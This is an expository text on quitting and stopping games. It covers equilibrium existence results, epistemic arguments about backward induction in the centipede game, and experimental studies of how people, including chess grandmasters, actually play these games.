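A tenant wants to stay in her flat, and her landlord wants her to leave. They take turns, starting with the tenant. On her turns she can move out, which gives her −1 and him 2. On his turns he can evict her, which gives her −2 and him 1. If she never moves out and he never evicts her, both get 0. The payoffs come from an example in *Deterministic multi-player Dynkin games* (Vieille and Solan, 2003). This game differs from the partnership only in the signs of the second player's payoffs, but it has no subgame-perfect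 equilibrium, even if the players can randomise.

To see why, suppose that it had one:

1. The game would have to end. The landlord can get 1 on any of his turns by evicting, so his expected payoff on each turn must be at least 1. If there were some chance that nobody ever acted, then after enough turns it would be almost certain that nobody would, and he could expect almost nothing.
2. The tenant can get −1 on any of her turns by leaving. Since the game ends with either −1 or −2 for her, she won't accept any risk of eviction. From each of her turns onwards, she must always leave before he evicts her, which gives him 2.
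3. The landlord therefore gets 2 by waiting on each of his turns and 1 by evicting. He never evicts.
4. If he never evicts, the tenant can stay forever and get 0, which is better than −1. So she was not choosing her best strategy, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

The tenant leaves only if the landlord might evict her, but he would rather wait if she is about to leave. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which she leaves at once because he plans to evict her at every turn, but his threat is not credible, as in the entry game.

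We can get around the problem by allowing a small error. An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. A subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium in every subgame. The tenant and landlord's game has one for every ε between 0 and 1, in which the tenant leaves on each of her turns and the landlord evicts with probability ε on each of his.

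When ε = 0.01, the landlord will eventually evict a tenant who never leaves, although it may take a long time. The chance that he goes 500 turns without evicting her is less than 1 per cent. Delay doesn't change the payoffs in this game, so she ends up with −2. Leaving now gives her −1, so she has no better strategy. On his turns, the landlord's expected payoff is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.99. He could get 2 by never evicting, so the most he can gain by changing his strategy is 0.01.

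Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2014), in *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon*, give several reasons for accepting approximate equilibria. Players may reasonably give up a tiny gain for stability. The payoffs in a model are often estimates, and a gain smaller than the margin of error is a poor reason to change strategy. Even a single player may need an approximate solution. In one of their examples, a player who stops at period *t* gets 1 − 1/*t*, and one who never stops gets 0. Stopping one period later is always better, so there is no best plan, but stopping at period 100 gives 0.99, and no other plan can add more than 0.01 to that.

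They also point out a weakness in the landlord's strategy. Suppose he draws lots on each turn and this time draws eviction. Evicting gives him 1 and ignoring the lot gives him 2, so he has a strong reason not to evict. His strategy is nearly best on average only because he rarely has to evict. Flesch and colleagues (2014) therefore define a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium, in which every action a player might take must itself be nearly best. They prove that this game has no such equilibrium if ε is less than 1/7.

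A cut-off solves the landlord's problem. Suppose a new law will ban evictions after 100 turns, so that a tenant who is still there can stay for good. The landlord moves on turn 100 and would evict, since he gets 1 if he evicts and 0 if he doesn't. The tenant would therefore leave by turn 99. Before that, the landlord waits, because he will get 2 when she leaves. The tenant gets −1 whether she leaves at once or later, so there are many solutions, but the payoffs are (−1, 2) in all of them. The same payoffs result from any cut-off after at least two turns.

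These are also the payoffs in the approximate equilibrium. The proof by Flesch and colleagues implies that every subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium has payoffs close to them when ε is small. So a cut-off gives a good guide to the payoffs here, whereas in the partnership it left out one of the two solutions. With a cut-off, the threat works because the landlord would take his last chance to evict. It must work for a different reason without one, since he can always wait another turn.

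The assumption that delay leaves payoffs unchanged matters too. If each turn of delay multiplies both players' payoffs by 0.99, the game has an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the tenant leaves with probability about 0.02 on each of her turns and the landlord evicts with the same probability on each of his. Waiting then gives the landlord about 0.99 × (0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.99 × 1) = 1, the same as evicting. The tenant is also indifferent, because she expects −1 either way. The landlord now expects about 1 on his turns, roughly half of what he gets in the approximate equilibrium, although waiting a turn reduces his payoff by only 1 per cent. This equilibrium isn't unique either, since there are others in which each player acts only on certain fixed turns.

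Vieille and Solan prove that games of this kind always have a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, for any number of players who move in a fixed order, even if attempts to quit sometimes fail. Endless games in general don't always have one. Flesch and colleagues (2014) change the tenant and landlord game so that neither player can end it, and the player whose turn it is chooses who moves next. If player 1 eventually keeps every turn, the payoffs are (−1, 2), and if player 2 does, they are (−2, 1). Otherwise both get 0. Player 2 can now punish player 1 only by keeping the turn forever, but at every point would rather hand it back. This game has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium if ε is less than 1/7.

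### Quitting at the same time without a last move

In *Quitting Games* (2001), Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille study games with no limit on the number of stages. At each stage, all players simultaneously choose whether to continue or quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit at that stage but not on when. If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0. Specialists usually reserve the name "quitting game" for this class, which excludes games like the centipede game, where players take turns.

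For example, suppose three players sit in a circle. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player round the circle gets 3, and the other gets 0. If two players quit together, they get 1 each and the third gets 0. If all three quit together, they all get 0. In one equilibrium, the players take turns quitting with probability 1/2, with player 1 at the first stage, player 2 at the second and player 3 at the third, and then the cycle repeats.

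When it is player 1's turn to randomise, quitting gives her 1. If she continues, there are three possibilities:

- Player 2 quits, with probability 1/2, and she gets 0.
- Player 2 continues and player 3 quits, with probability 1/4, and she gets 3.
- Both continue, with probability 1/4, and she is back where she started, with an expected payoff of 1.

Her average payoff from continuing is therefore 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, so she is willing to randomise. At that stage player 2 expects 2 and player 3 expects 1. Either would get 1 by quitting out of turn, so neither gains by doing so. The cycle could also start with player 2 or player 3, which gives two more equilibria with different payoffs.

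Solan and Solan (2018), in *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems*, review the proven results on these games. Solan showed in 1999 that every three-player quitting game has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. It takes one of two simple forms: either each player's probability of quitting is the same at every stage, or at most one player might quit at any given stage, as in the example. *Quitting Games* shows that an ε-equilibrium exists for any number of players, provided that each would rather quit alone than with others. Robert Simon extended this result to a wider class of games in 2012.

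Solan and Vieille found a four-player quitting game that has ε-equilibria, but when ε is small, none of them takes either simple form. Nobody has shown whether every four-player quitting game has an ε-equilibrium.

Players can avoid this difficulty if they all see a new random number at each stage. They can use the number to decide whose turn it is to risk quitting, even if it doesn't affect their payoffs. Solan and Solan prove that every quitting game with such a signal has an ε-equilibrium, however many players there are. In *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2026) describe a set of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium payoffs for games in which exactly one player randomises at a time.

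In a stopping game, the payoffs from quitting can also change over time and depend on random events that everyone sees. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (November 2026), Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz proved that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, as long as the payoffs are not so extreme that their averages are undefined. They also proved this for any number of players if the public events remain random enough, for instance by including a fair coin toss at every stage. The players can then use the coin tosses as the public signal. It is still unknown whether the result holds for more than three players without that condition.

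| Stopping game | Is there an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε? |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of stages | Yes, by backward induction |
| Two players, no last stage | Yes |
| Three players, no last stage | Yes, as Simon and colleagues proved |
| More than three players, no last stage, with enough shared randomness | Yes, as Simon and colleagues proved |
| More than three players, no last stage, without it | Unknown |
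| Three players who can stop at any instant | Not always |

Quitting games belong to a larger class, stochastic games, in which the players' choices can also move them between situations. Solan and Vieille (2025) settled the question for another part of this class in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) still lists the general problem as open for three or more players.

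These results all show that an equilibrium exists, but none shows that it is unique. Finding out whether there are others can be very hard. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) considers games with finitely many positions, simultaneous choices and chance moves. No algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether it has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in a given range. The paper gives the first algorithm for an approximate version of this problem that allows a small error in both the payoffs and the players' incentives.

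### Judging a claim that the prediction is unique

When someone claims that a game with quitting options has only one possible result, work through these questions:

1. **What ends the game if nobody quits?** If nothing does, backward induction has no starting point. Look for solutions in which players always quit, never quit or randomise, and check what a player would gain by never following the plan.
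2. **Is the cut-off real?** A contract that expires is part of the game. If the modeller added the date for convenience, move it and then remove it, and see whether the result changes. Moving it is not enough, since every fixed date gives the same answer in the partnership.
3. **What does each player know when choosing?** If players choose at the same time or cannot see an earlier move, draw the information sets. Then find every equilibrium of each subgame, including the mixed ones, and solve the earlier moves once for each. Ask as well whether the players know each other's payoffs, because a small doubt was enough to change the result for the chain store.
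4. **Does anyone face a tie?** If so, solve the game for each way of breaking it.
5. **What exactly is unique?** The claim may concern the first move, the path, the payoffs or the full strategies. With an eviction ban after turn 100, the payoffs are unique but the date when the tenant leaves is not.
6. **Did the author rule out other equilibria with an extra assumption?** Forward induction gives a single prediction for the coordination game with an exit, but only if player 2 treats entry as deliberate. Anyone who relies on this should say so and give evidence that the real players would reason this way.
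7. **Is the equilibrium exact or approximate?** If it is approximate, ask how large ε is compared with the payoffs, and whether a player would sometimes have to carry out a costly threat.

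## Whether rational players must follow the solution

In the solution of a centipede game, player 1 stops at once because player 2 would otherwise stop at the next node. But player 2 gets to choose only if player 1 has made a move that the solution rules out. Game theorists disagree about what player 2 should conclude from such a move, and therefore about whether rational players must follow the solution.

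Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses these payoffs for a game with four moves:

```
1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> 1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> (6, 5)
│          │          │          │
S          S          S          S
│          │          │          │
(2, 1)     (1, 4)     (4, 3)     (3, 6)
```

By backward induction, both players would stop at every node.

### The surprise move

Suppose player 1 continues anyway. Player 2 can stop and get 4. If he continues, he gets 3 if player 1 stops at the third node, or 6 if she continues and he stops at the fourth. He should therefore continue if he thinks the chance that she will continue again is more than one in three.

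Before the game, he had reason to put that chance at zero, because a rational player 1 who expects him to stop at the fourth node will stop at the third. But by the same reasoning she should have stopped at the first node, and she didn't. Rosenthal described this difficulty in 1981, using another small game. In that game, he wrote, a player 2 who gets to move has "clear evidence" that player 1 is not following any Nash equilibrium strategy. Player 2 must then decide whether to ignore that evidence or allow for the possibility that she will act against her own interest again. Rosenthal thought nothing sensible could be said about player 2's choice without information that the tree leaves out.

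The doubt about player 2 also undermines the case for stopping at the first node:

1. Player 1 stops at the first node because she expects player 2 to stop at the second.
2. Player 2 would stop there only if he thought she was likely to stop at the third.
3. By the time he chooses, she has already departed from the solution, so he may doubt that she will follow it at the third node.
4. If his doubt is strong enough, he continues. A player 1 who foresees this can continue, stop at the third node and get 4 instead of 2.

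Her first move may therefore pay off because it looks irrational.

In 1987, Ken Binmore questioned backward induction, arguing that rational players would not necessarily use their backward-induction strategies after a departure from the predicted path. He restates this claim in a later paper, *Rationality and Backward Induction*, and considers it generally accepted.

Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that anyone could consult to find the rational choice in any strategic situation. He asks whether it could ever recommend strategies other than those of backward induction. The entry for player 2's first choice is awkward because, if the book advises player 1 to stop, player 2 needs that entry only when player 1 has ignored the advice.

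Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, proves that rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every play of a game like this. Common belief in rationality means that both players believe that both are rational, both believe that both believe this, and so on. Suppose they still held this common belief after player 1 continued at the first node. She would expect player 2 to stop at the fourth node, he would expect her to stop at the third, and she would expect him to stop at the second. But then she should have stopped at the first node for 2 instead of continuing for 1. So the players cannot hold all of these beliefs after she continues. Reny argues that it can therefore be rational to depart from the solution, even if the players start with a common belief in each other's rationality.

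What player 2 should do depends on which belief he thinks is missing. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, offers three possible explanations of a surprise move. Applied to the game above, they give:

| Player 2's explanation | What player 1 will do at the third node | Player 2's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| She is irrational and chooses at random | Continue with probability 1/2 | Continue, for 4.5 on average |
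| She is rational but thinks he chooses at random | Continue, for an expected 4.5 instead of 4 | Continue, for 6 |
| She is rational and thinks he is too, but expects him to think she chooses at random | Stop, for 4 | Stop, for 4 |

Only the last explanation gives player 2 a reason to stop. Ben-Porath thinks it is hard to argue that any of the three is clearly more plausible than the others.

A defender of backward induction can reply that player 2 needs to predict only player 1's next choice. Even if her first move was foolish, she may still prefer 4 to 3 when she reaches the third node. This is correct, but it assumes that her first move gives him no evidence about her next one.

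### Common knowledge of rationality

Whether rationality leads to backward induction depends on what the players know about each other. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The argument for stopping at the first node of the four-move game needs only part of this chain. Player 1 must know that player 2 knows that player 1 knows that player 2 is rational. Each extra move adds another level of knowledge, so a centipede game of 100 moves needs 99 levels.

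Game theorists model knowledge with a list of possible states, one of which is the true one. Each player can rule out some states but not others, and knows a statement if it is true in every state that they cannot rule out. Here is an example with three states:

| True state | States player 1 cannot rule out | States player 2 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| α | α | α, β |
| β | β, γ | α, β |
| γ | β, γ | γ |

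If a statement is true in α and β but false in γ, both players know it when the true state is α. But player 2 thinks the state may be β, where player 1 could not rule out γ and so would not know the statement is true. Player 2 therefore does not know that player 1 knows it, and it is not common knowledge. In this model, only statements true in all three states are common knowledge.

Players can never rule out the true state, so whatever they know is true, but people can be certain of something false.

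### Rationality at every node

Aumann (1995), in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality*, proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information. Apt and Simon show that the proof works for any finite game of this kind in which no player faces a tie. Each state in the model specifies a full strategy for every player. A player is rational if, at each of their nodes, they know of no other strategy that would give them more from that node onwards. This applies even at nodes the player knows the game will not reach.

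In the four-move game, the proof goes as follows:

1. Player 2 gets 6 by stopping at the fourth node and 5 by continuing. Since he is rational, he plans to stop there.
2. Player 1 knows that he is rational, so she knows his plan. She would get 4 by stopping at the third node and 3 by continuing, so she plans to stop.
3. Player 2 knows all this, so he plans to stop at the second node for 4 instead of 3.
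4. Player 1 knows that too, so she stops at the first node for 2 instead of 1.

The comparisons are the same as in backward induction, but each step back requires another level of knowledge. The assumption is also consistent. Apt and Simon's example is a model with a single state in which everyone follows the solution.

Critics, including Binmore, objected to the assumption about nodes that the game never reaches. Player 2's plan for the second node is based on his knowledge, before the game starts, that player 1 would stop at the third. In the proof, he cannot reconsider this even if she surprises him by continuing at the first node.

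The philosopher Robert Stalnaker constructed a model that does let players reconsider, and in which common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee the backward-induction outcome. We can see how this might happen in a quitting game where the players' interests coincide:

```
1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> 1 ── C ──> (3, 3)
│          │          │
S          S          S
│          │          │
(2, 2)     (1, 1)     (0, 0)
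```

By backward induction, both players always continue and each gets 3. Now suppose player 2 is sure that player 1 will stop at the first node. If player 1 continued instead, player 2 would doubt her judgement and think she would probably also choose badly at the third node and stop, leaving them with nothing. He would therefore stop at the second node to get 1. Player 1 knows this, so she stops at the first node to get 2. Each choice is best given what the player would believe when making it, even though player 1 would in fact have continued at the third node.

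As Apt and Simon explain, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that Aumann's and Stalnaker's results are compatible because they define rationality differently. Stalnaker judges a choice at a node that the game does not reach by what the player knows in the nearest state where the game does reach it, which may differ from what the player knows in the original state. Aumann uses the player's knowledge in the original state, where player 2 knows that player 1 would choose 3 over 0, so player 2's plan to stop is irrational.

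### Rationality only at nodes that play reaches

Aumann's 1998 theorem avoids this dispute for the centipede game. It assumes common knowledge, at the start, that players will choose rationally at the nodes the game reaches. A choice is rational if the player does not know, when making it, of a strategy that would give them more. The players' plans for all other nodes need not be rational.

We can follow the proof in a three-move version of the game. Player 2 no longer has a choice at the end, so if player 1 continues at the third node, the payoffs are (3, 6):

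```
1 ── C ──> 2 ── C ──> 1 ── C ──> (3, 6)
│          │          │
S          S          S
│          │          │
(2, 1)     (1, 4)     (4, 3)
```

1. If the game reaches the third node, player 1 stops there, because she gets 4 instead of 3. Both players therefore know that the game will not go past the third node.
2. Suppose the game could reach the third node. Player 2 must have continued at the second node, knowing that player 1 would stop next and leave him with 3. He could have had 4 by stopping, so his choice was irrational. This contradicts the assumption, so the game cannot reach the third node.
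3. The second node is now the last one the game could reach. To get there, player 1 must have continued at the first node, knowing that player 2 would stop next and leave her with 1. She could have had 2 by stopping. The game therefore cannot reach the second node either, and she stops at the first.

The same argument works for any number of moves. If some later node were the last that the game could reach, the player who moves just before it would already have stopped. The proof that every Nash equilibrium ends at the first node uses the same comparison, but it assumes that each player responds to the other's actual strategy. Aumann assumes only common knowledge of rational choices. He does not have to say what player 2 would think after a surprise, because none occurs under this assumption. Bonanno's *Rational play in games* also avoids hypothetical choices, by describing only the actual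 play and the players' beliefs at the nodes reached.

This weaker assumption is not enough for every quitting game. In the entry game, suppose both firms know that the incumbent would fight, so the challenger stays out. The challenger's choice is rational and the incumbent never has to choose, so common knowledge of rationality at the nodes reached is compatible with this empty threat. The 1995 theorem rules out the threat because fighting would be irrational at the incumbent's node.

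It also matters when we judge what a player knows. Aumann shows this with the three states α, β and γ described above, now with strategies for the three-move game:

| State | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Continue at the first node, stop at the third | Continue | (4, 3) |
| β | Stop at the first node, but would continue at the third | Continue | (2, 1) |
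| γ | Stop at the first node, but would continue at the third | Stop | (2, 1) |

Suppose we use what players know *at the start of the game* to judge their choices at the nodes reached. In α, player 2 continues at the second node and gets 3, although he could have had 4 by stopping. But at the start he cannot tell α from β. In β, player 1 would continue at the third node, so player 2 would get 6 by continuing at the second. Player 2 therefore does not know at the start that stopping would be better, so his choice is rational under this definition.

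Player 1 is also rational by the same test. In α she knows that player 2 will continue, and she gets 4, the most she can get in this game. In β and γ she does not know whether he would continue, so she does not know that continuing would give her more than stopping. Both players are therefore rational in all three states, which makes their rationality common knowledge, yet the game reaches the third node in α.

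The example fails if we judge player 2 by what he knows when he chooses. Once the game reaches the second node, he can rule out β, because player 1 stops at the first node in β. He then knows that the state is α and that she will stop at her next move, so continuing is irrational.

### Certain but wrong

Both of Aumann's theorems assume knowledge, which cannot be false. Ben-Porath instead assumes certainty, which means a player gives something probability 1 but can still be wrong. He assumes that at the start of the game, both players are rational, both are certain of this, both are certain that both are certain, and so on. If a player turns out to be wrong, they form new beliefs that fit what they have seen, and Ben-Porath does not otherwise restrict those beliefs.

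Under these assumptions, the four-move game can end at any of the first three nodes. It ends at the third if player 1 misleads player 2. He was certain that she would stop at once, so when she continues, he concludes that she is choosing at random and continues too. She predicted this and stops at the third node for a payoff of 4. The game ends at the second node if she expects to mislead him but he recognizes her plan and stops, taking 4 and leaving her with 1. In both cases the players are rational and start out certain of each other's rationality, but at least one of them is certain of something false.

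The game cannot reach the fourth node. To get there, player 1 would have to continue at the third node, even though she is certain that player 2 is rational and would stop at the fourth.

Ben-Porath proves that we can find the possible outcomes by eliminating strategies, provided no player gets the same payoff at two ends. First we delete every strategy for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Then we repeatedly delete any strategy for which some alternative is better whatever the other player does. An alternative can be a random mixture of strategies. In the four-move game, this removes player 2's plan never to stop and then player 1's, but nothing else that affects play. If we extend the same payoff pattern to six moves, the game can end at any of the first five nodes. In Selten's chain-store game, the store can fight entrants under the same assumptions.

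An apparently small extra assumption restores the result that player 1 exits immediately in centipede games of any length. Each player must give some positive probability, even if only one in a million, to the other's true strategy and beliefs, and the players must be commonly certain that both do so. If player 1 then continues, player 2 has seen something he thought unlikely but possible. He can discard the possibilities in which she stopped, and she is rational in all those that remain. He therefore has no reason to doubt her rationality, and she cannot profit from surprising him.

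### Explaining a surprise

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi limit what players may conclude from an unexpected move. Under what they call strong belief, each player keeps believing that the other is rational as long as some rational strategy fits the moves so far. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) explain in *Epistemic Game Theory* that when players apply this rule repeatedly, each assumes the other is using the most sophisticated reasoning that fits those moves.

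In the four-move game, this means player 2 should accept Ben-Porath's explanation that player 1 continued because she expects him to underestimate her. He cannot conclude that she chooses at random, because a rational player might also have continued. He also cannot conclude that she thinks *he* chooses at random, because her move makes sense even if she believes he is rational. If she expects him to underestimate her, she plans to stop at the third node, so he should stop at the second. She can foresee this, so she stops at the first.

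The result is the backward-induction outcome, although player 2 reasons by forward induction, treating player 1's surprise move as deliberate. Dekel and Siniscalchi report that strong belief gives this outcome in perfect-information games without ties, as long as the model includes every belief the players might hold. A model that doesn't may leave out the belief that makes a surprise move rational. In their example, a coordination game with an exit, removing one of player 1's possible beliefs means player 2 can no longer explain her entering as rational. He can then believe anything, and she may leave instead.

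The opposite interpretation, that the surprise was a mistake, can also support backward induction. Ben-Porath assumes that the players are commonly certain of rationality at the start of the game. They are also commonly certain that each of them thinks mistakes could lead to any end of the tree, but always expects any particular future mistake to be very unlikely. Under these assumptions, the players choose the backward-induction strategies. If player 1 continues unexpectedly, player 2 thinks that she made a mistake and expects her to stop next time.

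This is plausible after one surprise, but Ben-Porath's assumption applies after any number of them. Slantchev gives the example of a 40-move centipede game in which each player has already continued ten times. It is hard to believe that all 20 moves were mistakes. He is more inclined to read them as a sign that the players will continue again, perhaps to get closer to the larger payoffs.

### From theorems to advice

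Aumann's theorems and Ben-Porath's are all correct, but they reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions. None of them shows that two particular people know, or are certain of, each other's rationality. If player 1 continues at the first node of a centipede game, the conditions of Aumann's theorems did not hold, but she may still have been rational.

Whether player 1 should continue depends on what she expects player 2 to do. In the four-move game, suppose she thinks he will continue with probability *q*. If she continues and plans to stop at the third node, she gets 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* on average. If *q* is greater than one third, this is more than the 2 she gets by stopping immediately. To advise her to stop, we would need evidence that this opponent is unlikely to continue.

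The surprise-move objection doesn't show that she should continue either. Player 2 might respond by continuing, but he might also see through her plan and leave her with 1. He must see through it if he holds the strong belief, but he can be rational without holding it.

Doubts about other people's rationality can matter even when nothing surprising has happened. In an example from Rosenthal, player 1 can take a fixed sum or let player 2 decide. Player 2 then chooses between an outcome where both players get nothing and one where player 1 gets a million dollars and he gets one dollar. Since player 2 prefers a dollar to nothing, backward induction implies that player 1 should turn down any fixed sum below a million. Rosenthal asked people what fixed sum they would consider as good as letting player 2 decide. Their answers were always below a million, even when he told them that player 2 was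 a very sensible person.

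## How people play quitting games in experiments

With the centipede payoffs in *Checkmate*, player 1 can gain on average by continuing even if player 2 is more likely to stop than to continue. Player 1 gets 4 dollars by stopping at once. If she continues, she gets 2 dollars if player 2 then stops, but if he continues, she can stop at the third node and get 16. Continuing therefore pays more on average than stopping if the chance that he continues is above (4 − 2)/(16 − 2) = 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Because the payoffs grow at a constant rate, the same threshold applies at every node except the last, where player 2 loses 64 dollars by continuing. In most experiments, players have continued far more often than one time in seven.

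### The first experiment and a replication

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play four-move and six-move games for money. The six-move game's payoffs were in the same proportions as those in *Checkmate*. Levitt and colleagues recount that McKelvey and Palfrey chose "an environment in which we expect Nash equilibrium to perform at its worst".

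Backward induction predicted play badly. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, player 1 stopped at once in 7 per cent of the four-move games, 1 per cent of the six-move games and 15 per cent of the games with higher payoffs. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that, of 662 games in total, 37 ended at the first exit and 23 reached the last node. Most ended in the middle or later, and players changed their behaviour little as they repeated the game.

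McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players believe a few of their opponents are altruists. With these payoffs, an altruist need not be very generous to continue. At the last node of the *Checkmate* game, continuing costs player 2 $64 and gives player 1 another $224, so player 2 will continue if he values a dollar for player 1 at more than about 29 cents for himself (64/224).

A few altruists can also lead selfish players to continue, much as a weak chain store fights to look strong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 player 2s are altruists who always continue. If 30 of the 95 selfish ones also continue at their first two nodes, then 5 of the 35 who get past the fourth node, or one in seven, are altruists. That is just enough to make continuing worthwhile for player 1 at the fifth node. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their data with a model that assumed 5 per cent altruists and some random error in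 choices and beliefs. In their model, selfish players randomise early in the game and become more likely to stop as the pile grows.

Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, repeated the experiment with its exact design. Their subjects played ten rounds with anonymous partners who changed each round. Play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster than in the original.

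Cox and James then changed one feature at a time. Players stopped earlier when the stakes were higher, and also when the player who had not stopped received nothing. If we make the second change to the *Checkmate* game, player 1 gets 0 instead of 2 if player 2 stops next. For continuing to be worthwhile, she then needs a 4/16 = 25 per cent chance that he will continue, up from 14 per cent. Backward induction gives the same answer either way, but continuing is riskier after the change.

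### When the total does not grow

In a game with a growing total, people may continue because they want to help the other player or avoid wasting the money on offer. In 1996, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey removed both reasons by keeping the total the same at every exit, so one player can gain from continuing only if the other loses. Their first exit splits the money equally, and at later exits the player who stops takes a growing share.

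A player who cares only about the total is indifferent between all the exits in this game. A player who dislikes inequality should stop immediately, and so should a selfish player who reasons backward. Yet Iriberri and colleagues report that fewer than half of the pairs initially did so, although more did with experience. Fey and his co-authors found no sign of altruists who always continued.

The total was constant in this game, so the players who continued cannot have been trying to increase it. This helps to separate generosity from error as a reason for continuing. Some of these players may have made mistakes, and others may have hoped that their opponent would make one. It is harder to tell why players stopped. They may have used backward induction, but they may also have wanted an equal split or the safety of a guaranteed half.

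### Two studies of chess players

Expert chess players seem the most likely to stop on the first move, because they are used to working out an opponent's replies several moves ahead. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2009) tested them in a six-move game and found that most stopped there. Levitt and colleagues then tried to follow the same field design as closely as possible, with 206 players at two American tournaments in 2008, and found almost the opposite.

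| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended at the first node | 69% | 3.9% (4 of 102) |
| Grandmasters who stopped at the first node | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| What players knew about their opponent | A chess player | Not told, but at a chess tournament |
| Other games with the same partner | None | Two versions of Race to 100 |

Levitt and colleagues report how often players stopped at each node, from which we can work out where all 102 games ended:

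| Where the game ended | Payoffs in dollars | Games | Share of players who stopped on reaching this node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | (4, 1) | 4 | 4% |
| Node 2 | (2, 8) | 10 | 10% |
| Node 3 | (16, 4) | 17 | 19% |
| Node 4 | (8, 32) | 25 | 35% |
| Node 5 | (64, 16) | 27 | 59% |
| Node 6 | (32, 128) | 12 | 63% |
| Far end | (256, 64) | 7 | – |

Given how the others played, continuing was more profitable than quitting at every node except the last. Player 1s who continued at the first node earned an average of $44.85, compared with the $4 they could have taken by quitting there.

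At the last node, 7 of the 19 player 2s continued and gave up 64 dollars each. No one moved after them, so a failure to look ahead cannot explain their choice. They may have wanted to reward player 1 for continuing three times, or they may have been careless. The share is high partly because only player 2s who have already continued twice can reach the last node. When Iriberri and colleagues asked people in advance where they would stop in a game with the same proportions, only 4 per cent of player 2s planned to continue at every node.

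Chance cannot explain the gap between the two chess studies. If we divided the 42 grandmasters at random into groups of 26 and 16, all those who stopped would end up in the larger group less than once in 100 billion tries. The additional games don't explain the gap either, because only 1.9 per cent of the pairs who played the centipede game before either version of Race to 100 stopped at the first node.

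A more plausible explanation is that the players had different expectations of their opponents. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew their opponents were also chess players. When the same researchers matched chess players with students in a laboratory experiment, the chess players were less likely to stop immediately. Rasmusen (2009), in *The Centipede Game*, concludes that it matters a great deal whether it is common knowledge that all the players can use backward induction.

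Levitt and colleagues did not tell players who their opponents were, although most of them probably guessed. One grandmaster who guessed became more willing to continue, explaining: "this man is my friend. I can trust him". His game reached the last node. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing to a draw in advance or arranging to split the prize money 60–40 between the winner and loser of a game. But they do not show that their players were more used to such deals than Palacios-Huerta and Volij's.

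Suppose 69 per cent of player 2s would stop at their first opportunity, the same share as the player 1s who did so in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's study. With the *Checkmate* payoffs, a player 1 who continued once and then stopped would get 0.69 × 2 + 0.31 × 16 = 6.34 dollars on average, compared with 4 dollars for stopping at once. Stopping at once is better only if more than six in seven player 2s would stop at their first opportunity. A grandmaster who expected to meet another grandmaster might reasonably have believed that. The other player 1s who stopped at once must have been just as confident, or must have applied the theory without asking how many of their opponents would follow it.

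### Race to 100

If a player continues in a centipede game, we can't tell whether they failed to reason backward or reasoned correctly about an opponent who would continue. Levitt and colleagues therefore had the same chess players play Race to 100, in which trust and generosity should make no difference. The winner gets 10 dollars and the loser gets nothing, and a player who reaches one of the winning totals can win whatever the opponent does.

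Each pair played both versions of the game. When players may add 1 to 9, the winning totals are 10, 20 and so on up to 90. When they may also add 10, the winning totals are 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89.

In 57 per cent of pairs playing the first version, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes from then on. This figure overstates how many individuals solved the game, because if one player missed the first opportunity, the other could take the next. Only 39 per cent of players solved it at their first opportunity. The second version was much harder, and only 13 per cent of pairs solved it from the first move. Two-thirds did not solve it until the total was 78 or 89.

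Most players could work out the end of either game. When a game was still unsolved, about three-quarters of the players who could take 89 or 90 did so. Few could reason all the way back, especially without round numbers to help them. Playing the easier version first helped. Among pairs who did so, 29 per cent had solved the harder version by the total of 12, compared with 14 per cent of those who started with the harder one. Even chess experts did not automatically transfer their skill at looking ahead to a game about adding numbers.

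Levitt and colleagues then compared each player's results in the two kinds of game. Only player 1 chooses at the first node of a centipede game, so the last column covers fewer people than the second column.

| Performance in Race to 100 | Players | Stopped at the first node of the centipede game |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in either version | 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Some mistakes, but solved one version on the first move or both before the last winning total | 66 | 0 of 17 |
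| Solved only one version before the last winning total, and not on the first move | 36 | 2 of 20 |
| Solved neither before the last winning total | 87 | 2 of 55 |

None of the best solvers made the backward-induction move in the centipede game, which is to stop immediately. The four people who did were all from the two weaker groups. Two of the best solvers reached the last node, and both continued there, although they could see that it would cost them money.

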